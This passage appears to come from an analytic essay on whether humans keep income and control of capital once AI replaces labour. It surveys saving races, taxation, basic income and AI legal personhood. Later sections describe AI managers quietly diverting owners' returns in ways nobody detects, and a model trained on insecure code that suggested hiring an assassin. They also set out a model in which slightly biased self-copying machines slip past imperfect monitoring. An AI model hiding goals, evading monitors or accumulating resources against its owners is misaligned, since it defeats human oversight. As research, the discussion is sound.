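Owners may save more than they would like because their rivals are saving. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. When it does, each household gains control of AI labour in proportion to its wealth at that moment, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Every household therefore saves more beforehand to increase its share, but because the total is fixed, they all consume less for no relative gain.

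The race to save pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it, but the extra saving lowers the return on machines. Households accept this poor return because capital also gives them a claim on future AI labour.

Here, people invest more in machines than the machines' output justifies, but the race stops when AI arrives. This overinvestment also depends on the total amount of AI labour being fixed. If investors could build as much AI labour as they could pay for, one household could gain without another losing. Maresca leaves that possibility to future work.

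Other contests have no end point. If two countries each own 100 robot soldiers and both buy another 100, neither is any safer, but if only one had bought more, the other would have been less safe. Forethought's essay calls goods like these "contest goods", and also counts hacking, lawsuits and marketing. Spending on lawsuits might level off, because beyond some point another legal argument doesn't change the verdict. Military spending might have no such limit, because if the larger force almost always wins, being ahead is worth as much with a million robots as with a hundred. The military share of output could then keep rising.

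David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, generalises this worry. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he predicts that even obedient AI could leave civilisation heading for "growth for growth's sake", an outcome nobody wants. States and companies that spend on people would fall behind those that spend on growth.

A company that reinvests everything outgrows one that pays dividends, but shareholders own both and can vote for dividends or sell their shares. A shareholder can sell only to someone willing to postpone consumption in her place, so if everybody wanted to consume at once, share prices would fall and firms would have good reason to move capital into consumer goods. Rivalry between states is harder to stop this way, because a country that spends its military budget on consumption may lose what it owns. If owners do follow premise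 3 to the point of abandonment, military competition seems to me the most likely cause.

### Investment in people as workers

Investors also put money into people's ability to work, through schools, training and some kinds of health care. That money is at risk much earlier than people's share of goods.

Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals who expect a task to be automated invest in AI rather than in the skills the task needs. With fewer skilled people available, automation becomes more necessary and more likely. Duvenaud expects investors to conclude that there is "no alpha in humans", meaning that investing in people won't earn more than the market's usual return. He predicts that they will question why they are funding universities when fully automated alternatives pay better.

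Investment could shift away from training people before any machine can do their jobs. Suppose a course costs $100,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $12,000 a year for 35 years. If other investments return 5%, the extra pay is worth about $196,000 today, so the course is worth taking. If the student expects AI to take over the job after ten years, the extra pay is worth only about $93,000, less than the course costs. If the job is safe from AI but other investments return 12%, the 35 years of extra pay are worth about $98,000, which is also less than the cost. A robot boom that raised returns elsewhere could therefore draw money away from training even for jobs that robots never take over.

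The cycle can correct itself. If too few people train as electricians, electricians' pay rises, which attracts students again. But higher pay also makes it more profitable to automate the work, as Trammell and Korinek point out. Which effect is stronger depends on whether engineers can build a robot electrician before new students finish training, and in many trades training people is still faster.

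Duvenaud also overlooks who pays for education. Governments and families pay for most schooling, and parents want more for their children than a good financial return. Even if employers no longer need graduates, universities can still sell courses to people who enjoy learning, much as gyms sell exercise to people who no longer do physical work. People could afford these courses if they owned the capital. But universities would serve only those with money, because poor students could no longer borrow against the higher wages that a degree now brings.

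### What the data-centre boom shows

Companies are building data centres quickly, but the money for them still depends on human consumers, so the construction does not by itself show that a machine economy has begun. A data-centre company buys chips because it expects to rent them to an AI developer. The developer expects a law firm to subscribe to its service, and the law firm has clients such as a supermarket chain, whose money comes from shoppers. If the shoppers disappeared, the supermarket would cut its legal budget, and the law firm, the AI developer, the data-centre company and the chipmaker would each lose revenue in turn.

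Investors pay for much of the construction before any of these customers do, so spending on AI can far exceed sales, just as spending on a new railway or drug can. The investors expect to get their money back from people, or from firms that sell to people, and a boom based on that expectation could collapse if those customers didn't buy. In a machine economy, orders for chips would stay steady while household spending shrank, because the buyers would be other automated firms reinvesting their own profits.

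Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows a measure that comes close to testing this. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product becomes income for capital and how much becomes wages, across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot costs $100, and its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $30 as profit and spends $40 on parts. If the parts supplier splits its $40 equally between workers and owners, capital receives $30 from the maker and $20 from the supplier, a share of 50%. A share of 100% would mean machines could reproduce themselves without any human work.

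As of July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak earlier this century. People still do much of the work of making machines, so the loops in von Neumann's model have not closed. However, the measure only tracks who does the work, and a fully automated supply chain could still make goods for people to buy.

The Stanford lab found no decisive sign of an economic transformation across its twelve indicators. It rated two of them as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have been rising for a long time, and the lab's method counts a persistent trend as evidence even when nothing has recently changed. Computers and similar equipment make up as large a share of business equipment as in the early 2000s, when companies had just equipped themselves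 for an internet whose customers were people. Long-term real interest rates are high but within their historical range, so there is no sign yet of the rush to save in Maresca's model.

A slowdown in AI spending would not disprove premise 3 either. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate, and calculates the best share of output to invest in AI each year. The share falls at first because new ideas become harder to find and the returns to research fall. Decades later it rises again, as AI takes over more tasks and capital earns a larger share of income.

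## Whether people without wages would still have money to spend

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson expects that people would still receive income even if capital's share of it rose to 100%. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, and humans own the capital. The owners don't need to be good at investing, because AI can do it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can quickly run more copies of them, and competition among the copies pushes their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, which leaves them nothing to save. If their pay stays higher, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

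As long as people own everything, the end of wages only moves money from some people to others. This is close to a matter of accounting, since people receive a total of 100 whether they get 60 in wages and 40 in profits or all 100 in profits.

The claim that AI wages would fall to running costs is less certain. One reader objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. Yet some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and keep a lasting advantage. Davidson replied that AI wages probably wouldn't fall quite that far, but would come close.

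Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, expects robots to multiply until their wages cover only their upkeep, while people live well on what they own. The idea came out of a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, and Caplan's slogan for it is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that growing populations become richer, and Thomas Malthus that they multiply until they can barely feed themselves. A reader replied that human wages would also fall to the cost of a robot's upkeep, which is probably less than a person needs, so the many people who own very little could not live on their wages.

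Davidson's and Caplan's arguments are both about humans as a whole. But Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own the assets, so the median person may be in a very different position from the average owner.

Suppose a country has ten households and an output of 1,000, of which 600 goes to wages and 400 to the owners of capital. Every household earns the same wage, but the richest owns 70% of the capital, the next four own 28% and the poorest five own 2%. Automation then doubles output and ends wages.

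| | Share of capital | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest household | 70% | 340 | 1,400 |
| Each of the next four | 7% | 88 | 140 |
| Each of the poorer five | 0.4% | 61.6 | 8 |

Total income has doubled, but half the households have lost 87% of theirs. If their share of capital stayed the same, output would have to reach 15,400 to restore their original income. From the doubled output of 2,000, that would take about 69 years at 3% growth, or about five years if output doubled every 20 months, as in Binder's calculation. Premise 4 can therefore be true for half the households in a rich country even if it is false for humanity as a whole.

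### Who owns capital now

Capital in the example is about as concentrated as household wealth in the United States. Trammell and Patel compare inequality in wealth and income using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for US incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all kinds of capital became equally productive and wages disappeared, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

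In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, even through a retirement account. Many other pensions have little capital behind them. US Social Security, like the public pensions of Germany and France, pays today's pensioners mainly from a levy on today's wages. If wages disappeared, the levy would raise nothing, and governments would have to find the money elsewhere.

Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation, since it doesn't help produce robots, computing or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. The land itself is worth little; the price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Living rent-free in a paid-off house matters a great deal to someone with no wage, but the house doesn't provide money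 for food.

Ownership is even more unequal across the world. The World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half about 2%. Poor countries have been catching up partly by importing machinery that makes their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop when workers are no longer needed. Income from natural resources wouldn't make up for the loss soon, because it is only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that income paid to foreign owners is unavailable to a country's people, just as income kept by an autonomous AI system would be.

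### What a small index-fund holding would yield

Fast growth could let people live on much smaller savings than they would need now. Suppose a person with no other income keeps their savings in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. The fund earns 50% a year, and the person withdraws $20,000 at the end of each year to live on.

| Starting holding | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
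|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30,000 | $25,000 | $6,250 | Nothing |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $50,000 | $55,000 | $73,750 | about $617,000 |
| $1 million | $1.48 million | $3.28 million | about $55 million |

People without wages could live off their capital indefinitely if its returns covered their living costs. At a 50% yearly return, someone who spends $20,000 a year would need $40,000 in capital. At a 5% return, they would need $400,000. In the 50% case, people who start with slightly more than $40,000 become rich within a decade, while those who start with slightly less run out of money in a few years. If robots halved the cost of living, the amount needed would drop to $20,000, but people with no savings would still have nothing to spend.

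The order of events matters as much as the amounts. A saver who starts with $10,000 and leaves it invested for four years has $50,625, which is enough to live on from then on. If returns rise several years before wages disappear, many small savers will be safe. If wages disappear first, the same people will have to sell their shares before returns rise.

Even a temporary benefit could get people past break-even. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander imagines someone who receives a basic income of $50,000 and invests half of it at a thousandfold yearly return, which yields $25 million in the second year. At the 50% return used above, the $25,000 would grow to only $37,500, but that is close to break-even. Most people would find it hard to save half of a smaller payment.

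### Index funds and private companies

Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that the objection amounts to saying everyone owns index funds and the state taxes AI. He doubted that a fund could track an economy during a technological revolution, and referred Davidson to an essay by Beren (2024). *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that an index follows established companies, whereas most of the growth in a revolution goes to new ones. No fund holds every start-up. The fastest-growing businesses may also need little outside money. Early industrialists, for example, borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits.

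If the fund in the example earned only 20% because the best investments were outside it, the break-even holding would rise to $100,000. The person with $50,000 would then run out of money in the fourth year.

Davidson answered that his argument did not rely on index funds, because people could have AI systems choose investments for them, as venture capitalists do for their clients today. He thought this would fail only if the systems were working against the people they served. Duvenaud replied on Kulveit's behalf that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. The law restricts most sales of shares in private companies to wealthy or professional investors, partly to protect everyone else from fraud.

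Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value and companies prefer to keep secret. Some private companies eventually sell shares to the public, but by then their early investors may have made most of the gains.

Another reader pointed out that these rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as they exclude people, so they don't explain why wealth would pass to machines. Davidson concluded that the rules favour people who have both legal access and good AI advisers. That is a good answer to the claim that all humans would lose out, but it implies a worse position for the median person.

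Beren's essay also explains how owners can get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If newcomers capture 1% of the economy's capital in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds, or after just one if newcomers capture half. The original owners may still earn high returns, and Beren thinks people could live far better than today even as their share shrinks towards zero. For people with savings, then, the argument supports only a relative loss.

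### Property rights when there are no wages

Kulveit also worried that people in countries such as the US and Britain treat property rights as a fact of nature, although those rights depend on a state that enforces them. Kulveit argued that people would depend on the state even more if everybody lived on dividends or benefits. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state and receiving income from capital instead of wages doesn't change that.

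Duvenaud answered that a theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn wages. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 in wages and $10,000 in dividends. If the government seizes her shares, she loses a fifth of her income and can start saving again. If she has no wage and lives on $50,000 of dividends, the same seizure leaves her with no income and no way to recover. Her legal rights are the same in both cases, but in the second a hostile government or a mistake by the state can ruin her. Davidson partly agreed, saying that the state matters more for people who rely on benefits.

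To reduce that dependence, he also suggested that the government tax AI once, give everyone a sum of money, and require by law that the money stay invested. People could spend only the yearly return. They would have an income of their own without a new political decision every year, although a later parliament could still change the law.

Another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that Davidson treated the economy in isolation. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that losing money, political influence or cultural influence can worsen the loss of the other two. Davidson wondered why each could not equally well protect the others, since people start out with all three. Neither side had evidence to settle this, but a median voter with no shares starts out with political and cultural influence but no money.

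### English landowners and kings

Some historical owners lost their position without anyone abolishing property. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land, which was the main form of capital, and dominated Parliament. Duvenaud said in an 80,000 Hours interview that the aristocrats could see industry growing and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believed they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

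Beren uses the same example but doubts that the aristocrats fell so far, since their descendants have modern medicine and travel and are probably better off than they would have been without industry. Readers who commented on a copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* also disputed how far the aristocrats fell. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and others who lost everything to war, revolution or land reform. Some aristocrats became industrialists. One reader asked for a chart of how many met each fate, but nobody could supply one.

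The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats had interests of their own. A reader suggested a closer parallel for AI that does what its owners want: if aristocrats had held, say, 60% of all capital, then 60% of the industrialists and workers would also have devoted themselves to making aristocrats richer. The aristocrats would then probably have kept their share. Their decline is a warning about relying on old assets in a new economy, and it applies most directly to people whose wealth is in houses. We can learn little from it about people with no assets, who have more in common with landless farm workers than with aristocrats.

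Income could go to humans on paper while they had no say over it. Kulveit compares this to the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from medieval customs collectors and still collects taxes in the King's name, although the King no longer decides how the money is spent. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power gradually or peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, their successors drove out James II, American colonists fought George III, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly to avoid the same fate. The reader thought this resembled a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others, more than a gradual loss of power.

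The British monarchy is fairly encouraging evidence that people without wages could still have money to spend. The King does almost nothing that the economy depends on, yet the state pays for his palaces and staff through a grant set as a percentage of the profits of the Crown Estate, a property portfolio he owns only in name. The government chooses the percentage, and cut it from 25 to 12 in 2024. He still lives very well. But he is one famous man, and supporting him costs each taxpayer very little.

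### Benefits, public funds and taxes

Benefits and other public payments give people money to spend, just as wages do, so they would also draw capital into producing goods for people. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) model an economy in which all income may eventually go to the owners of capital, and they favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy.

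US output is now about $95,000 per person, so paying everyone $20,000 a year would take roughly 21% of it. All taxes together already take about a quarter of output, and part of that revenue would disappear along with wages. But if output grew by 20% a year and the payment stayed at $20,000, the cost would fall to about half a percent of output after 20 years. Recipients would be no poorer unless prices rose, but their share of the economy would be very small. *Redistributive Policies* therefore recommends linking a basic income to the growth of capital or its income.

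Giving people capital instead of cash automatically ties their income to company profits. Under "universal basic capital", everyone would hold an equal stake in a fund that owned part of the country's companies. *Redistributive Policies* adds that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become unequal again. It also discusses a scheme in which the state auctions permits to build robots and computers and pays the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

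The best-known public fund of this kind is in Alaska. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund holds over $100,000 per resident, but the dividend was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have repeatedly paid less than the law's original formula provides, mostly to cover other public spending, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that they could. In the dividend's favour, it has survived more than forty years in a democracy. But it has never been enough to live on, and residents' equal right to it has not prevented cuts.

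Promises by companies are easier to break. A windfall clause commits a company to share profits above some very high level. OpenAI's early structure had a similar purpose. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the rest was to go to a non-profit. In 2025 the company replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about a quarter of them.

The main taxes now fall on work, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that governments could lose this revenue just when people most need support. Their paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a two-stage transition in which a consumption tax could become the main source of revenue as wages fall. If its rate stays constant, this tax doesn't change the return on saving, because owners pay the same percentage whether they spend now or later. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026),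 separates final services from productive investment. Under that distinction, a government might tax an AI tutor that a family pays for, but not the AI that runs a factory.

A consumption tax raises little if little output goes to consumers. Suppose output is 100 and the government takes a fifth of everything people spend on themselves. It collects 16 when people consume 80, but only 0.8 when they consume 4, as they might if very patient owners reinvested nearly everything. Owners would pay more later, when they spent their wealth, but people without capital would need the money before then.

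Korinek and Lockwood's second stage begins when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for themselves. Human consumption may then be too small to tax, so they propose taxing the AI systems directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many trees to cut from a growing forest. Suppose AI-run capital starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. If the government takes 20 each year, the capital stays at 100 and people receive 20 a year indefinitely. If it takes a tenth of the capital each year, people receive only 10 at first, but the amount doubles about every seven years. The best rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later. Any such tax also requires a government with the power to collect it from the AI systems.

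Owners of capital can move it abroad to avoid a tax, and this gets easier as growth speeds up. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Machines that need no local workers can also go almost anywhere. Land can't move, but income from land and other natural resources is currently too small for a tax on it to support everyone. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax on capital would require international agreement, and they aren't confident that countries would reach one.

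Taxation may still work despite these problems. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments have invented new kinds of public finance after earlier economic upheavals, though sometimes late. Examples include the welfare state in the late nineteenth century and the modern income tax in the early twentieth. But those governments needed healthy workers and willing soldiers, and governments may need them less once human labour loses its value.

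### Why a state would keep paying

Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed their people in order to be strong, and so have had good reason to educate them, let them start businesses and keep them fairly prosperous. Workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. If AI did the work and the fighting, a state would gain nothing by spending on people, and rival states might pull ahead by spending the money on AI instead. Laine thinks people would be irrelevant to the state's power and so, unlike feudal peasants, not even worth exploiting.

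Davidson largely accepts this as a route to the concentration of power. Laine doesn't predict mass poverty. He thinks governments could afford a basic income if AI were powerful enough, and he mainly fears a society where nobody can rise without inherited wealth. He explains why payments might stop, but not how likely that is.

Voting is the most obvious reason for government payments to people without wages to continue. Governments already pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax "immortal unemployed plutocrats", even if they oppose wealth taxes today. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier to justify, because high taxes could no longer discourage anyone from working hard and many people see inherited wealth as undeserved.

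Duvenaud doubts that democracy would survive the change. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines 30% or 40% of people with no jobs and plenty of time to protest. Governments would find this intolerable and restrict people's freedom, since they would no longer need to let them move about freely to get to work. People living on a basic income paid from a fixed budget would also have reason to argue that others deserved less, though they could instead unite to demand a larger budget, which would benefit all of them. Wiblin points out a tension in the idea that people would lose power because they had become so effective at demanding things. Duvenaud accepts this description but admits he has no conclusive argument that people would end up without even a small income.

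Oil-rich countries are a partial test, because their governments depend much less on taxing workers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves the revenue in a public fund that helps pay for services. Equatorial Guinea has had the same president since 1979, and its oil has enriched his family while much of the population has stayed poor. The comparison suggests that political institutions can survive after the state stops needing workers, if they are strong beforehand. But even Norway still relies on its people's work, and Laine notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

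Altruism might help people who can't secure support by voting. Laine calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1% of it could give everyone in the world the equivalent of $500,000. Giving everyone $20,000 would take between 11 and 12 doublings. Even if wealth doubled every year, that would take more than a decade, so donors would have to give a much larger share at the start, when people first lost their wages.

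Davidson thinks that keeping everyone alive would soon cost very little relative to the economy, at least if families did not become enormous. Alexander agrees that a basic income would need a limit on the number of children, because otherwise one person could have a million and claim a payment for each. With such a limit, even a slightly generous government or a few kind billionaires could support the whole population, until competition for land and energy raised the cost.

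About 800 million people still live in extreme poverty, even though closing the gap between their incomes and the poverty line would cost well under 1% of world output. Rich countries spend far more on their own pensioners than on much poorer foreigners. If that pattern continued, Americans without shares would have a fair chance of receiving an income, because they can vote for one. People in a poor country with little capital of its own would depend on taxpayers abroad, in whose elections they cannot vote.

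## Whether AI systems could own or direct capital for their own ends

Voters and donors can support people without wages only while people control the capital that would pay for that support. Premise 5 is that capital will become AI-held, meaning that AI systems decide how to use it and no human can in practice reclaim it.

The factory owner could lose control in three ways. A new law might let the AI system that manages the factory own it outright. The owner might die and leave the factory to a trust whose only instruction is to expand production. Or she might remain the registered owner, with every official record looking the same as before, but approve every plan the AI manager proposes because she can no longer follow its reasoning.

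### What the law allows

An AI system cannot own property in its own name under American law, but Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may come close to allowing it. In July 2026, its secretary of state and the head of the software firm Norm Ai proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would run day to day. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that such a company could hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name, within a supervised trial. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. It has also met resistance in Washington, where the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run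 companies* (2026).

Each company would have one member, or owner, which could be a human or another company. If the member is a company, it must have an owner too. Unless the law requires the chain of ownership to end with a human, two companies could each be the other's only owner.

Some AI-run companies may already be legal. A 2023 article in *Science*, mentioned by Stan, argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI system from running a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern had earlier described one method. A person sets up a company, writes into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The uniform act that many states follow would dissolve this company after 90 days without a member, so the method may not work for long.

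Other states have banned or proposed banning legal personhood for AI, the status that lets a person or company own property, sign contracts and go to court. Four states have banned it (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee), according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient, and AI Frontiers lists it among several recent bills that would stop them from owning property or holding corporate office.

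Both articles treat permanent bans as premature. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and recommend that natural persons keep control.

These bans would block outright ownership, but they would do less to restrict companies that a person owns on paper but that follow an AI system's decisions. American courts also usually settle disputes about who runs a company under the law of the state where it was formed, so an Ohio ban on AI directors might not apply to a Delaware company that does business in Ohio.

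Lawmakers might even give AI systems property to protect people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes two ways to hold AI agents accountable. A state could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for all its actions. But few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and instructions to agents are becoming very general. Alternatively, the state could make the agent a legal person with assets that it controls and that a court could seize if it caused harm.

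Seizing an AI agent's assets would not help victims much if it had few. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an economist's argument that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their business among many of them. Even if the law required each entity to hold $10,000, the victims of one that caused $1 million of damage could recover only 1% of it.

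China is also encouraging companies in which AI does most of the work. Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026) describes official support for businesses consisting of "one person + AI". Chinese policy documents define these businesses inconsistently, but some require a single shareholder who is a natural person, so that a human owns the company.

A trust can also hold capital without any human beneficiary. English courts generally reject private trusts that serve only a purpose, because nobody could enforce them in court, but Delaware and several other American states allow them. In 2022 the founding family of the clothing company Patagonia put all its voting shares into a trust that exists to protect the company's purpose. People run that trust and can change its plans. If the trustee were instead a company run by an AI system, and the deed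 named no beneficiary and required the trustee to expand production, the capital would be AI-held even if the AI obeyed the deed exactly.

### AI agents that spend and invest

AI systems already make spending decisions, though nearly always with money that people can take back. In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. That autumn, the research firm Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and four of them lost money. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these experiments show the usual arrangement, in which the AI directs the capital while a company owns it and can stop at any time.

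PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the Delaware plan mainly as a legal framework for "agentic commerce", in which AI agents buy and sell. Hadfield and Koh call an agent that shops for someone a proxy consumer. It can compare far more products than a person can, but nobody can fully specify their preferences, so it will sometimes choose badly.

Whether these mistakes affect investment depends on how they are distributed. Suppose 1,000 people send AI agents to buy apples or pears. If as many agents wrongly choose apples as wrongly choose pears, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. If all the agents have the same slight bias towards pears, the price of pears rises and farmers plant too many pear trees. Hadfield and Koh say that prices stay reliable if each buyer is small compared with the market and the agents'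 mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

An AI agent can consider more options than the person it serves but may still choose worse if it misjudges what that person wants. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of other clones for a partner for their human. Each clone represents its human slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, people would find a better match by meeting just two others themselves.

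Owners who cannot follow a manager's reasoning usually compare its results with those of other managers. This works badly if all the managers have the same fault. Suppose every investment fund could earn 10% a year, but AI managers everywhere spend two percentage points of that return on projects the owners would reject. Every fund reports 8%, so no owner sees a reason to complain. *Post-AGI Economies* defines the gap between a delegate's aims and its principal's welfare for a single chain of delegation. Here the gap would exist across the whole market, and owners could not detect it by comparing funds.

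AI managers might well have such faults, because developers cannot be sure what goals their training produces. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. When a user described problems with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do. A slight preference for building more data centres than shareholders want would be much harder to notice than such an obvious failure.

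### Machines that make more machines

Even a slight bias can have large effects if it helps the biased machines multiply. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity, and can switch off any machine. Each machine turns electricity into output, which its software divides between copies of the machine and goods for people. The software makes a set number of copies first, and each copy inherits the same software, which people cannot rewrite.

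A simple version with invented numbers shows how adding machines can leave people with nothing. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Machines last one round, so each must make one replacement to keep their number steady. With 100 machines, each gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, enough for a replacement and one consumer good. People get 100 goods, the most this economy can provide. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces only its own replacement, so there are no goods left for people.

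Now suppose a software error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumer goods. If buyers can see the error, they pay nothing for its copies. Its owner can sell only 0.9 goods but pays 1 for the electricity, so the owner switches it off and the error disappears. If buyers cannot tell the copies apart, they pay the same for all of them. With copies and consumer goods both selling for 1, the owner earns 2 from either kind of machine and has no reason to switch the faulty one off. The number of faulty machines then grows by 10% a round. If one machine in 1,000 starts with the error, faulty machines outnumber sound ones after about 73 rounds.

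Prices direct resources to people only if buyers can reward machines for serving people. In this case, a firm earns the same income from an extra copy of a machine as from a consumer good, and each extra copy makes further copies. Competition normally removes wasteful firms, but it does not remove this waste because no firm loses money by making the copies.

Ely and Szentes's main result is that even very accurate monitoring does not solve the problem. Buyers get an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine has made, and reject the whole batch if the reading is too high for a sound machine. For example, readings might be off by up to a tenth of a copy in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer.

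| Extra copies per round | Chance of rejection | Change in the faulty line per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

Buyers stop machines that take far too much but miss those that take slightly too much, because a small excess is easily mistaken for a measurement error. In the model's only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes. In the example, the most successful faulty line doubles in about 140 rounds. With monitoring ten times as accurate, doubling takes about 14,000 rounds, which gives people plenty of time to find the problem. The proof also assumes that measurement errors near the maximum are vanishingly rare. If every error up to a tenth of a copy were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of rejecting even the machine with 1% extra copies, and its line would die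 out.

The result depends on both imperfect transparency and the assumption that nobody can repair or replace the software. In the stable outcome, machines and electricity both sell for nothing, so anyone who had a machine with sound software could run it for free and sell consumer goods at a large profit. In the model, no such machine is for sale and nobody can write the software for one, whereas real developers keep old versions of their AI systems and train new ones.

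The Marginal Revolution blog post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests three other changes to the model. Costs might rise as machines multiply, which would slow down machines that mostly copy themselves. People might offer machines better contracts instead of only destroying the faulty ones they detect. Faulty machines might multiply at the expense of other machines rather than people.

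Philosophers have also questioned the comparison with natural selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that evolution will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and resources. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. If people choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose dogs, selection can favour obedience. Ely and Szentes's model applies when buyers try to choose in this way but cannot observe the systems well enough to do so.

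### Owners who spend nothing

Selection can also work through saving, with no copying and no faulty software. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and spend 4% of their wealth each year. A fund owns the other 1%, earns the same return r and spends nothing. If both grow continuously from a total of 100, after t years people own 99 × e^((r − 0.04)t) and the fund owns e^(rt). These amounts are equal when

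e^(0.04t) = 99

which gives t ≈ 115 years. The return has cancelled out, so it does not affect the date. After another 115 years, the fund owns 99%.

People's absolute wealth depends on the return. At 5%, they have just over three times as much capital after 115 years as they started with, and can spend three times as much. At 3%, they spend more than they earn, and over the same period they lose about two-thirds of their capital. If returns stay at 5%, people keep getting richer even as their share of capital goes to zero.

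The 115-year figure also depends on people spending 4% of their wealth a year, whatever return they earn. At a 50% return, the owner in the earlier saving table with a curvature of 2 would spend 26% of her wealth a year. If everyone did the same, the fund would catch up in about 18 years.

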